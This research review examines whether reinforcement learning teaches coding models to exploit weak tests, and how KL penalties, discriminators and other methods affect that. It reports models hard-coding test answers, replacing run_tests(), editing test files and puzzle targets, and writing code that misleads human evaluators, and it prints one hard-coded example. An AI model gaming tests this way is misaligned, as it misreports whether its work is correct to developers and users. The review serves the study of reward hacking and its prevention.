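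A program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones is a false positive. Before training, 15.3% of Qwen's samples that passed the original tests were false positives. In the runs that used the original tests as the reward, this share averaged 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. If training had taught the model to exploit weak tests, the share should have grown.

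Test-fitting didn't grow in the other two models either, and in DeepSeek-Coder it fell slightly. Zhang then trained DeepSeek-Coder and Llama again for 800 steps and still found no growth. The DeepSeek-Coder result is fairly reliable, but the Llama runs were so noisy that Zhang would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

False positives were also more common on tasks where the untrained models' samples had included some. On those tasks, 46% of the programs that Qwen was rewarded for were false positives, compared with 2% on the other tasks. Zhang looked at 11 persistent sources of false positives, each with a characteristic wrong output. For nine of them, that output made up at least as large a share of the untrained models' false positives as of the trained models'.

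Training could change a model's probabilities too little to affect which programs it writes, so Zhang also checked the probabilities in DeepSeek-Coder and Llama. After adjusting for length, Zhang found no detectable increase in the probability of false positives relative to correct programs. The smallest detectable change was between 0.001 and 0.0024 nats per token. For a 60-token program, a change of 0.0024 nats per token would shift the odds by only about 15%.

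Zhang calls this selection rather than learning. The models already made these mistakes before training, the weak tests accepted them, and their share among passing programs stayed the same. The reward overstated progress, since Qwen earned 8.4 points more in training with the original tests than with the extra ones. But on held-out tasks, the model trained with the extra tests was only 0.20 percentage points better. The one-sided 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance.

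These false positives are evidence about wrong-but-passing programs in general, but little evidence about test-fitting. Zhang searched for signs of deliberate hacking, such as stored test answers, and found none. For the most common persistent mistake, all 55 wrong programs were different. They resemble the arithmetic formula more than the dictionary. Only 48% of Qwen's 2,821 false positives had real bugs. The rest had other causes, such as extra tests that rejected correct code.

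The training was also mild, raising Qwen's score on held-out MBPP tasks by only 2 to 3 points. In the simple model with one logit per program, the odds between passing programs hardly change if each has a low probability, and here the mistakes took many different forms. So the result doesn't show that the odds would stay about the same in a run where one test-fitting program is already fairly common, or where the pass rate goes from very low to nearly 100%.

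Weak tests did more harm in *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which trained agents to fix issues in whole code repositories. It compared two runs on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with tests strengthened to reject shortcuts that had passed the originals. The model trained with the strengthened tests scored 59.1 after 200 steps, while the one trained with the original tests scored at most 55.5 through step 350. The result probably differs from Zhang's partly because all of the original test suites here had known weaknesses, while the initial samples revealed none in about two thirds of Zhang's tasks. The scores measure how well the agents learned to fix issues, so they don't show whether the weaker tests changed the model's preference or just gave it less useful feedback.

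### A small number of bad examples

In the experiments by Helff and colleagues and by Zhang, any tendency to pass without solving the task came from the model's earlier training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduced such a tendency through *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate example answers. It then measured the effect of reinforcement learning on that tendency.

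Their task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model receives a solution file and a test file and returns edited versions of both, so it can pass by solving the puzzle or by changing the test or the puzzle. Every false pass is therefore test tampering rather than test-fitting. For example, Qwen2.5-3B couldn't reach 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, so it changed the target to 175, which is 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. The researchers separately check whether the model solved the original puzzle, but this doesn't affect the reward.

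Eight open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters were trained with GRPO, using a group size of eight. The listed training settings don't include a KL coefficient. With reinforcement learning alone, only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to tamper, while the other six got better at solving the puzzles.

For the next experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example answers. Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 that passed the tests, as a developer who relied on the tests would. Fewer than 200 of these, about 1.2%, passed by tampering. The researchers fine-tuned the six models on the 15,599 answers and then trained them with the same reinforcement learning as before.

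After fine-tuning, the models still almost never tampered. But during reinforcement learning, the tampering rate peaked between 80% and 90% for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 96% in its final evaluation. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

When the researchers removed the tampering examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, the same reinforcement learning produced almost no tampering, and the model ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles. So the reward alone was not enough to make this model tamper. The few bad examples made tampering likely enough that the model tried it during reinforcement learning and was rewarded for it.

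The share of bad examples also mattered. Khalifa and colleagues tested three smaller models with 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained tampering. The models began tampering earlier with 10% or 20% than with 5%. Llama 3.2 3B ended up tampering about 80% of the time at every share, while Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19% at the lowest share and roughly half at the higher two.

Some of this growth could come from filtering, because tampering is the only way to pass a puzzle the model can't solve. But the preference between tampering and real solutions also changed in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. As tampering spread, the share of puzzles these models really solved fell. Filtering alone would have kept real solutions in proportion to tampered ones, because both earned the same reward for passing.

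A likely reason is that Qwen2.5-7B uses the same parameters on every puzzle. It almost always tampered by making the test function return true, which works on every puzzle, including those it could have solved.

### From tampering to test-fitting

Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the trained models problems from HumanEval, which the models had not been trained on. They included up to three of each problem's tests in the prompt and told the models that only passing counted. They used GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether the programs that passed these visible tests had copied values from the tests or returned a constant chosen to pass.

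In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of passing programs that did this was 4% before any of the training and 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 3% to 38%. In Qwen3-8B it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning, so most of that model's increase came from the reinforcement learning itself. For a problem about summing squares, Qwen3-8B wrote

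```python
if lst == [1, 2, 3]:
    return 6
elif lst == [1, 4, 9]:
    return 14
else:
    return 0
```

where the two branches are exactly the two visible tests. Programs with ordinary bugs didn't count. For example, Khalifa and colleagues excluded a program that sorted a list and limited how fast its values could rise, but forgot that the first value had to be 1.

This is the clearest case of a changed preference for test-fitting. The training never rewarded answers to HumanEval problems, so it can't have filtered them. It also mostly rewarded a different behaviour, since the models passed by editing files rather than storing answers. They seem to have learned a broader tendency to aim for passing the tests. In line with this, penalizing tampering during training on the puzzles reduced Qwen2.5-7B's test-fitting on HumanEval from 38% to as little as 15%.

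The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on GPT-5 nano's judgements. Its labels matched human labels on 84% to 96% of the checked HumanEval programs from the three fully trained models, but on only 75% and 80% of those from the two Qwen2.5 models before training. The low starting rates are therefore less reliable than the large increases. The prompt's emphasis on passing may also have encouraged test-fitting, although it was the same before and after training. The trained models' rates were lower, between 10% and 14%, on harder problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website.

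### How rare can the behaviour be at the start?

Tampering can also become common without any bad examples in fine-tuning. In a 2025 experiment that Khalifa and colleagues cite, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The prompt said that `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, but it didn't mention that the model could replace this function by defining its own with the same name.

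Before training, the model tried to replace the test function in 0.09% of its answers. The researchers trained it with GRPO for 200 steps, using groups of 16. The write-up doesn't give a KL coefficient. The model learned the trick in every run, usually after 80 to 100 steps. In the final evaluation, 79% of answers passed only the model's own version of the tests, and another 14% solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function. When the researchers closed the loophole during training, the rate of false passes was about zero.

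This is also test tampering, although some answers also stored test answers, hard-coding a few results and then checking only those. In some runs, the model first wrote correct answers that also replaced the test function, then later wrote wrong answers that replaced it. This suggests that the model's preference changed, since it had been writing correct solutions earlier in the run.

Each training step used 256 answers, so at the starting rate of 0.09%, the model would attempt test-fitting roughly 20 times in the first 80 steps, even if training didn't make attempts more common. Each successful attempt on a hard problem would stand out because most of the other answers in its group would fail.

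*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) argues that the outcome of reinforcement learning depends on how many groups of attempts can be expected to contain a success with a new action. In its experiments, agents trained with GRPO in a small artificial world, by default without a reference model. When the expected number of groups was below a threshold, training strengthened what the agents already did. Above the threshold, the agents learned the new action and applied it across different rules, because every success strengthened the same shared mechanism. The exact threshold is specific to that world, but the same principle could explain why a rare form of tampering either never takes hold or becomes dominant.

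EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a negative result that fits this explanation. The researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 different exploits, ranging from adding a particular comment to altering the inputs that the grader used to compute its expected answers. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to use the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for them. In one run, the measure of hacking rose a fifth as fast as the reward. Even this measure overstated the hacking, because many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that weak tests had missed.

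With 26 exploits, succeeding with one may not help the model much in finding the others, whereas the `run_tests()` trick worked on every problem. EleutherAI suggests another explanation, that Qwen3 models don't readily generalize a tendency to hack. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of a new set when the prompt asked them to. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used them about 25% of the time and Qwen3 less than 5%. The two explanations are compatible, and both help show why results from one model and one loophole are a poor guide to others.

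### Are the trained model's answers still probable under the original model?

Researchers also debate more broadly whether reinforcement learning adds anything to a model or only makes some of its existing answers more frequent. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues measured the perplexity of trained models' answers under the base model. They concluded that the base model could already be expected to produce all of the reasoning the trained models used. Training made correct answers more frequent but often reduced the range of problems a model could solve when given many attempts.

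*Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared base models with their trained versions at the token positions where the two differed most. It measured how probable the trained model's top token was under the base model. With a training method called DAPO, only about 5% of these tokens had a base probability below 1%. With another method, SimpleRL, almost none did. Training therefore mostly promoted tokens that were already plausible under the base model.

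Training can reverse the preference for general code. In the illustrative digit-sum figures with the tests in the prompt, if training raised only the probability of the dictionary's opening brace, from 1% to 90%, the model would almost always write the dictionary. Perplexity wouldn't reveal this reversal, because the dictionary already had a lower average surprisal than the general program before training.

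Several later papers dispute the claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing new:

- *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a new method for 1,000 steps. The trained model solved three problems from a 2025 mathematics contest that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained version solved. Its 15 correct answers to these problems had very high perplexity under both of the other models.
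- *KARL* (2026) trained a search agent based on the model GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds, the better of two attempts scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the original model.
- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints from pretraining, which raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When supervised fine-tuning on the same questions came first, reinforcement learning mainly improved pass@1.

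The KARL result shows that good answers became much more frequent, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the original model couldn't have produced them. The perplexity result is stronger evidence of a large change, though it rests on only three problems. The pretraining result suggests that the answer depends on the starting point, since a model that has already learned the solutions from examples has less to discover. None of these experiments measures test-fitting, but they show that reinforcement learning can sometimes make very improbable answers common, so a low starting probability doesn't guarantee that a test-fitting program will stay rare.

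An earlier paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), examined how *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) affects the style of code. In RLHF, the reward reflects human approval instead of the result of a test suite. Human evaluators judged the programs and could write their own unit tests. Before training, the model's incorrect programs typically failed the first of these tests. After training, some passed all of them, and the incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, which made their mistakes harder for the evaluators to find.

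This was a move away from the readable code that people prefer, but part of the change could come from which programs people approve. If they reject wrong programs whose mistakes are easy to see, the wrong programs they approve will be harder to read, even if the model's preference among wrong programs never changes. Complex code also isn't necessarily improbable, as the earlier example of a long chain of branches shows.

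## Does the strength of the KL penalty change how much models exploit their tests?

In theory, training to the optimum with any KL penalty above zero preserves the reference model's odds between passing programs. In practice, developers mostly use very small penalties or none, and a training run can end long before that point. The few experiments that vary the penalty suggest that common values do little to stop a model from exploiting its tests.

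### Penalties in published recipes

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), β was 0.001 and training ran for 10,400 steps. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current model to balance exploration against stability, so the base model was the reference for only the first 400 steps. The better-known R1 had the same β and replacement schedule in its first stage of reinforcement learning, but it started from a model already fine-tuned on example answers.

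*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, removed the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to write long reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway, so limiting that distance is unnecessary. This is a reasonable argument about ability, but it doesn't address which of several passing answers the model will prefer. The experiments also used only maths problems with whole-number answers, so the model had no test suite to fit.

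Other developers disagree about the penalty too. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and GLM-4.5 dropped the penalty so that their models could move further from the starting point, while Kimi K2's developers kept it for stability. Helff and colleagues used the default Olmo 3 configuration for the logic puzzles in which models listed labels instead of writing rules, so those runs probably had no penalty either.

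*Scaling Up RL* (2025) defends the penalty as a way to keep training stable, keep outputs varied and reduce overfitting to "spurious reward signals". Only the last reason has much to do with test-fitting. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training without a penalty easily collapsed, and a penalty coefficient (β) of just 0.0001 prevented this. *Through the Valley* (2025), a study of small language models, used the same value.

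*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) disabled the KL penalty for maths training. *DeepTool* (2026), which trained models to use tools, includes a KL term in its objective but sets the coefficient to zero, so a published formula alone doesn't show whether a run had a penalty.

| Recipe | Starting model | β | Surprisal that a reward gap of 1 offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero | Base model | 0.001 | 1,000 nats |
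| *DeepSeek-R1*, first stage of R1 | Fine-tuned on example answers | 0.001 | 1,000 nats |
| *Through the Valley* | Fine-tuned on long reasoning | 0.0001 | 10,000 nats |
| *DAPO* | Base model | 0 | No limit |
| *DeepTool* | Fine-tuned on reasoning examples | 0 | No limit |

The last column is 1/β, the exchange rate from the theory. In the illustrative digit-sum figures, the dictionary had a surprisal of only 37 nats even when the prompt omitted the tests. All of these penalties are weak by this measure, because at the optimum none would make a test-fitting program of ordinary length so improbable that its reward could not make up for it.

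### Other details that change the penalty

The same β can have different effects in different training code. The code has to estimate the KL divergence from samples, and it can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared several methods at β = 0.1 while training Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems. Methods whose gradients were correct on average consistently did better than a common method whose gradients were not.

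DeepSeek's published objective has the form of that common method. For an output x, let ρ(x) = π_ref(x)/π(x). The objective contains the estimate

$$k(x) = \rho(x) - \log\rho(x) - 1$$

The average of k over the model's outputs is the KL divergence. But training follows the gradient of k on outputs it has already sampled, and on average this is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence with the two models swapped. If we treat each output as a whole, the optimum for the swapped penalty is

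$$\pi(x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}{\lambda - r(x)}$$

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two programs with the same reward still keep their reference odds, so the main result survives. The exchange rate doesn't. When β is small, failing programs keep a total probability of about β, however rare the passing ones were. In the earlier hard task, where the reference model wrote the test-fitting program 1,000 times as often as the general one, a β of 0.001 would leave the test-fitting program with about 99.8% of the probability.

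Most recipes also use *clipping*. Once a token's probability has risen by a factor of 1 + ε since the current batch of outputs was sampled, the reward stops raising it. The next batch starts from the new probability, so clipping limits how fast a model changes but not how far. *DAPO* sets ε to 0.28 for increases. If the opening brace of a dictionary starts with a probability of 1%, it could reach 85% after about 18 batches. The first stage of R1 used an ε of 10, which would allow the same change in two batches.

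### Tampering with and without a penalty

Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute compared training with and without a KL penalty in *Preliminary investigation* (2026). They used coding problems that the model solved less than 2% of the time. The test environment had three weaknesses that let a program pass without solving the problem. The prompt described them and asked the model not to exploit them, but the reward depended on whether the tests passed.

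Olmo 3 32B learned to exploit the weaknesses in three runs without a KL penalty and three with β = 0.02. Qwen2.5-32B did too, in one run of each kind. The penalty made up about 2% to 3% of the total loss. It also made the models' written reasoning less likely to mention the exploit they went on to use.

This is test tampering rather than test-fitting, but it resembles the hard task in theory. Real solutions are so rare that the exploit earns most of the rewards, and the penalty is too weak to deter it. *DAPO*'s method, which these runs used, divides rewards by their standard deviation, so the gap between a pass and a failure is at least 2. At β = 0.02, that gap offsets at least 100 nats. If the model at first used an exploit only once in a million attempts (a surprisal of 13.8 nats), the standard formula implies that β would have to be above about 0.14 before the optimum favoured failing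 over tampering. The true starting rate may well have been higher, because the prompt explained the exploits.

The experiment compares only two values of β, so a much stronger penalty might still delay or prevent the tampering. The same three exploits also worked on every problem, which makes them unusually easy to learn. Golechha and colleagues add that companies with closed models generally don't disclose whether they use a KL penalty, so it is hard to judge how closely these runs resemble commercial training.

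In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzles in which a model can pass by editing the test file. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on answers from o4-mini, 10% of which contained tampering. They then trained it to pass the tests, with the KL coefficient β set to 0, 0.001 or 0.01, and checked its answers separately against the original test file. The tampering rate was above 96% for all three values.

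This result contradicts the theory's prediction for the optimum. Suppose the fine-tuned model solves a puzzle with probability s and tampers with probability h. At the optimum, nearly every answer passes and the odds between tampering and real solutions stay the same, so the model solves the puzzle with probability about s/(s + h), which is at least s. Real accuracy should therefore not fall below its starting level, apparently about 20%. But with a tampering rate above 96%, it can't have been higher than 4%. Evidently, these runs did not end near the optimum and the penalty did not preserve the odds.

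As in the earlier Countdown-Code runs, a likely reason is that the same edit works on every puzzle. The penalty does little to stop that edit from spreading. If the fine-tuned model tampered 10% of the time, the same rate as in its fine-tuning examples, tampering every time would mean a divergence of only 2.3 nats. At β = 0.01, the penalty would be 0.023, compared with a reward of 1 for passing. Even from a starting rate of 1%, the penalty would be 0.046.

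Damani and colleagues explain this differently, arguing that the KL penalty works on individual tokens, while tampering is a property of the whole output, and that a tampered answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one. A few surprising tokens can indeed turn an honest answer into a tampered one. But the token divergences add up to the divergence for the whole output, so the main problem is that the reference model already assigned tampering a fairly high probability.

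A weak or absent penalty is not enough to cause exploitation either. Zhang's runs on ordinary Python tasks had no KL penalty, yet the share of wrong programs that passed the tests didn't grow. The difference probably comes from the tasks and the starting model. The starting model mattered in *Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write CUDA kernels, low-level programs for graphics processors. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied or called the existing PyTorch version instead of writing its own. When it couldn't write a correct kernel, these answers were probably the only ones to earn a reward, and GRPO's normalization gave that reward more weight.

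The *Kevin* team responded by starting from QwQ-32B, a more capable model that they describe as "a stronger prior". In the theory's terms, this turns some hard tasks into easy ones. It wasn't enough, because the new model wrote kernels for the simple operations and left the computationally heavy ones to PyTorch. The team then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's built-in operations. Such answers were neither test-fitting nor test tampering, since PyTorch computes the right result on every input, but they took over in the same way as in the hard task.

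### Where a penalty does help

Ackermann and colleagues compared training with no penalty, with a KL penalty, and with their own method, gradient regularisation, on several tasks. The table shows their results with small Qwen2.5 models. The first three rows show the share of comparisons won against reference responses, and the others show accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Source of the reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
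|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Learned reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Exact answer check | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Exact answer check | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

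The KL penalty helped when the reward came from a learned reward model or a judge, but not when a rule checked the exact answer. It helped most for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a judge, where accuracy fell to 1.9% without the penalty. The judge could see the correct answer, but models trained without the penalty learned to add extra brackets and made-up HTML tags that confused it.

Text like this probably has a very low probability under the reference model, which is when a KL penalty should work best. The penalty was also much stronger than in the recipes above. With β = 0.05 and a correctness score of up to 2, fooling the judge could offset at most 40 nats, compared with 2,000 at β = 0.001. Editing a test file after seeing examples of such edits, or copying test answers from the prompt, is much more probable from the start, so even β = 0.05 might not prevent it.

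### Gradient regularisation

Gradient regularisation is meant to steer training towards regions where the reward is more accurate. It subtracts a term proportional to the squared size of the reward's gradient, which favours flat maxima, where small changes to the model's parameters hardly change the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a mistaken reward is often a sharp peak, where two similar outputs get very different scores. If the true reward changes smoothly, at least one of those scores must be wrong.

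Calculating the extra term exactly would take a lot of compute, so they approximate it. They calculate the gradient for a batch, move the parameters a tiny distance along it, and calculate the gradient again on the same outputs. The difference between the two gradients, divided by the size of the move, shows how to change the parameters to make the gradient smaller.

In the table, this method beats both alternatives in every row, though it used a higher learning rate. On MATH, a harder set of problems with an exact answer check, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 57.6% with gradient regularisation and 54.8% with neither regularisation nor a KL penalty. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the problems rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with regularisation and fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without it. None of these experiments involved code.

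The method might not favour general programs. Its mathematical argument assumes continuous outputs and a smooth true reward, but changing one character can break a correct program. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour maxima that are flat but wrong. A program that ends the test process early with a success code might be such a maximum, since it would pass whatever the rest of its code did. A dictionary of test answers is less robust, because one wrong digit makes it fail.

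### Replacing the reference model

The same paper studies *reference resets*, which periodically replace the reference model, a method DeepSeek also used. Each stage that reaches its optimum multiplies a program's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r(x)/β), so k stages should give the same result as a single stage with a penalty of β/k. For R1-Zero, which had 26 stages, the equivalent penalty would be about 0.00004.

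Ackermann and colleagues found that resets nevertheless worked better than a weaker fixed penalty. They used a learned reward model to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and measured the true reward with a larger model that had supplied the training labels. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they compared β = 0.3 with resets to β = 0.06 without. After five resets, both runs scored about the same on the training reward model, as the theory predicts, but the run with resets had a clearly higher true reward. Gradually lowering β to β/k without changing the reference model also helped, but not as much.

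The theory describes only the optimum of each stage, while the difference probably comes from how training gets there. After each reset, the gradient grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the model's current outputs. The next stage then started where the reward was more reliable. Resets beat a tuned fixed penalty by 8 to 16 percentage points in win rate in three of the four models tested, and made almost no difference in the fourth.

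These reset results all come from learned reward models, and it isn't clear that they carry over to pass/fail tests. A test suite gives every passing program the same reward, whichever region the model is in. If the model has become more likely to fit its code to the tests by the end of a stage, a reset would also weaken any protection the original reference model gave.

### Rewarding human-like code among programs that pass

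Instead of strengthening the KL penalty, a developer can give passing programs different rewards. Damani and colleagues do this with a *discriminator*, a second model that learns to distinguish example answers from the answers of the model in training. The reward is

$$R(x) = \mathbf{1}[x \text{ passes}]\cdot D(x)$$

where D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is one of the examples. A failing program gets nothing, however human it looks. The discriminator keeps learning as the model changes, so it can respond to new habits.

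On Countdown-Code, this method reduced tampering to 1% and raised real accuracy to about 60%. Tampering increased briefly around step 30 and then fell. Damani and colleagues suggest that once tampering became common, the discriminator began using it to identify the model's own work.

This works even though 10% of the examples contained tampering. An ideal discriminator estimates the probability that an answer came from the examples as its frequency there, divided by the sum of its frequencies in the examples and in the model's output. Suppose the model tampers 90% of the time. A tampered answer then gets 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1, while an honest solution gets 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, nine times as much. If the model's tampering rate falls to 10%, both get 0.5 and the pressure against tampering stops. The measured rate of 1% is lower than the 10% in this calculation, perhaps because the model's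 tampered answers still looked different from o4-mini's.

The discriminator therefore discourages an exploit more strongly as it spreads. The KL penalty also discourages the exploit, but far too weakly at β = 0.01. When Damani and colleagues added the discriminator's score to the test reward instead of multiplying the two, a tampered answer could still earn the full reward for passing, and the results on Countdown-Code were worse.

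Another experiment tested the method on bug fixing, using 22,000 Python programs with human fixes. Ordinary training on test results taught the model to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. With the discriminator, the model made small edits like those of human programmers, and accuracy rose from 50% to 65%. These results concern style and don't show whether fewer of the passing fixes failed on other inputs.

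Damani and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in a third task, writing stories. Stronger penalties kept the stories closer to human ones but limited the gain in reward, and even the strongest penalty left them less human-like than the discriminator did. The reward came from a language model's judgement, so the result supports the general trade-off but is weak evidence about code.

No experiment in the paper measures test-fitting. On Countdown-Code, the "human-like" examples came from another language model, and the tampering was visible in the returned test file. A discriminator trained on human code would probably flag a dictionary of test answers, because people rarely write one for a task like the digit sum. It would be less likely to flag the arithmetic formula, because a person could have written it.

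### Likelihood as a tie-break

A developer could also use a language model's likelihood directly to break ties between passing programs. Suppose a failing program gets 0 and a passing program gets

$$r(x) = 1 + \alpha \log q(x)$$

where q(x) is the base model's probability for the program, given a prompt that describes the task but omits the tests. The weight α has to be small enough that passing is always better than failing. With a standard KL penalty, the odds between two passing programs at the optimum become

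$$\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi^*(y)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\left(\frac{q(x)}{q(y)}\right)^{\alpha/\beta}$$

With the tests hidden, the illustrative gap in surprisal between the dictionary and the general digit-sum program was 33.3 nats. α would have to be about 0.21β to cancel a 1,000-to-1 preference for the dictionary. At β = 0.001, an α of that size changes the difference in reward between the two programs by only 0.007.

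In a real run, a difference of 0.007 would normally be far too small to matter beside the difference between passing and failing, but normalization can change this. If all 16 programs in a GRPO group pass, only the tie-break makes their rewards differ, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that difference. For example, if half of the group gets 1 and the other half 0.993, the normalized rewards are +1 and −1. *DAPO* discards groups in which every answer is correct, so the tie-break would stay small there.

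Hard tasks are a bigger problem because their correct solutions are often long. A correct program with 300 tokens at 0.3 nats each has a total surprisal of 90 nats, more than the four-entry dictionary. With the earlier estimate of about 8 nats per hidden test, a table would need 11 entries to have a higher surprisal. Averaging over tokens avoids this but would reward a model for padding its programs with predictable text.

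Another option is to leave the reward unchanged and compute the KL penalty against a reference model whose prompt omits the tests. The optimum would then preserve the odds from that prompt, which strongly favour the general digit-sum program. The penalty should cover only the program, because reasoning about the tests would be very improbable under this reference model. UK AISI applied the penalty to the final output alone in one variant, so this part is feasible. But a penalty as weak as those on Countdown-Code would probably not preserve these odds either.

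Selecting among passing programs by likelihood after training is simpler, but it made little difference in the experiments by Li, Fernandes and colleagues. It might be better at rejecting programs that store answers than programs with ordinary mistakes, which were probably most common in those experiments.

### Costs of a stronger penalty

A stronger penalty also slows useful learning. With the exact answer check on GSM8K, it lowered the accuracy of Ackermann and colleagues' smallest model from 52.1% to 44.2%, although they hadn't tuned β for that task. UK AISI cites a 2025 finding by Vassoyan and colleagues that a KL term can restrict exploration even when it makes up only 1% of the loss.

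Removing the penalty also has drawbacks. *APO* (2025), which trained a model on text and images, found that the model learned faster and did better at most steps without a penalty. Later in training, however, its performance became less stable and started to fall, while the model with the penalty kept improving and did consistently better on general benchmarks outside the training task. A developer might therefore keep a small penalty for reasons unrelated to test exploitation.

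A stronger penalty also lowers the reward for correct but unusual code. If a correct program uses a rare algorithm and has 50 nats more surprisal than a typical failing attempt, a β of 0.02 cancels the whole reward for passing. The penalty can't distinguish a program that is improbable because it stores test answers from one that is improbable because few programmers know the right method. A discriminator trained on human code or a likelihood tie-break would have the same problem, although both can still give every passing program a higher reward than a failing one.
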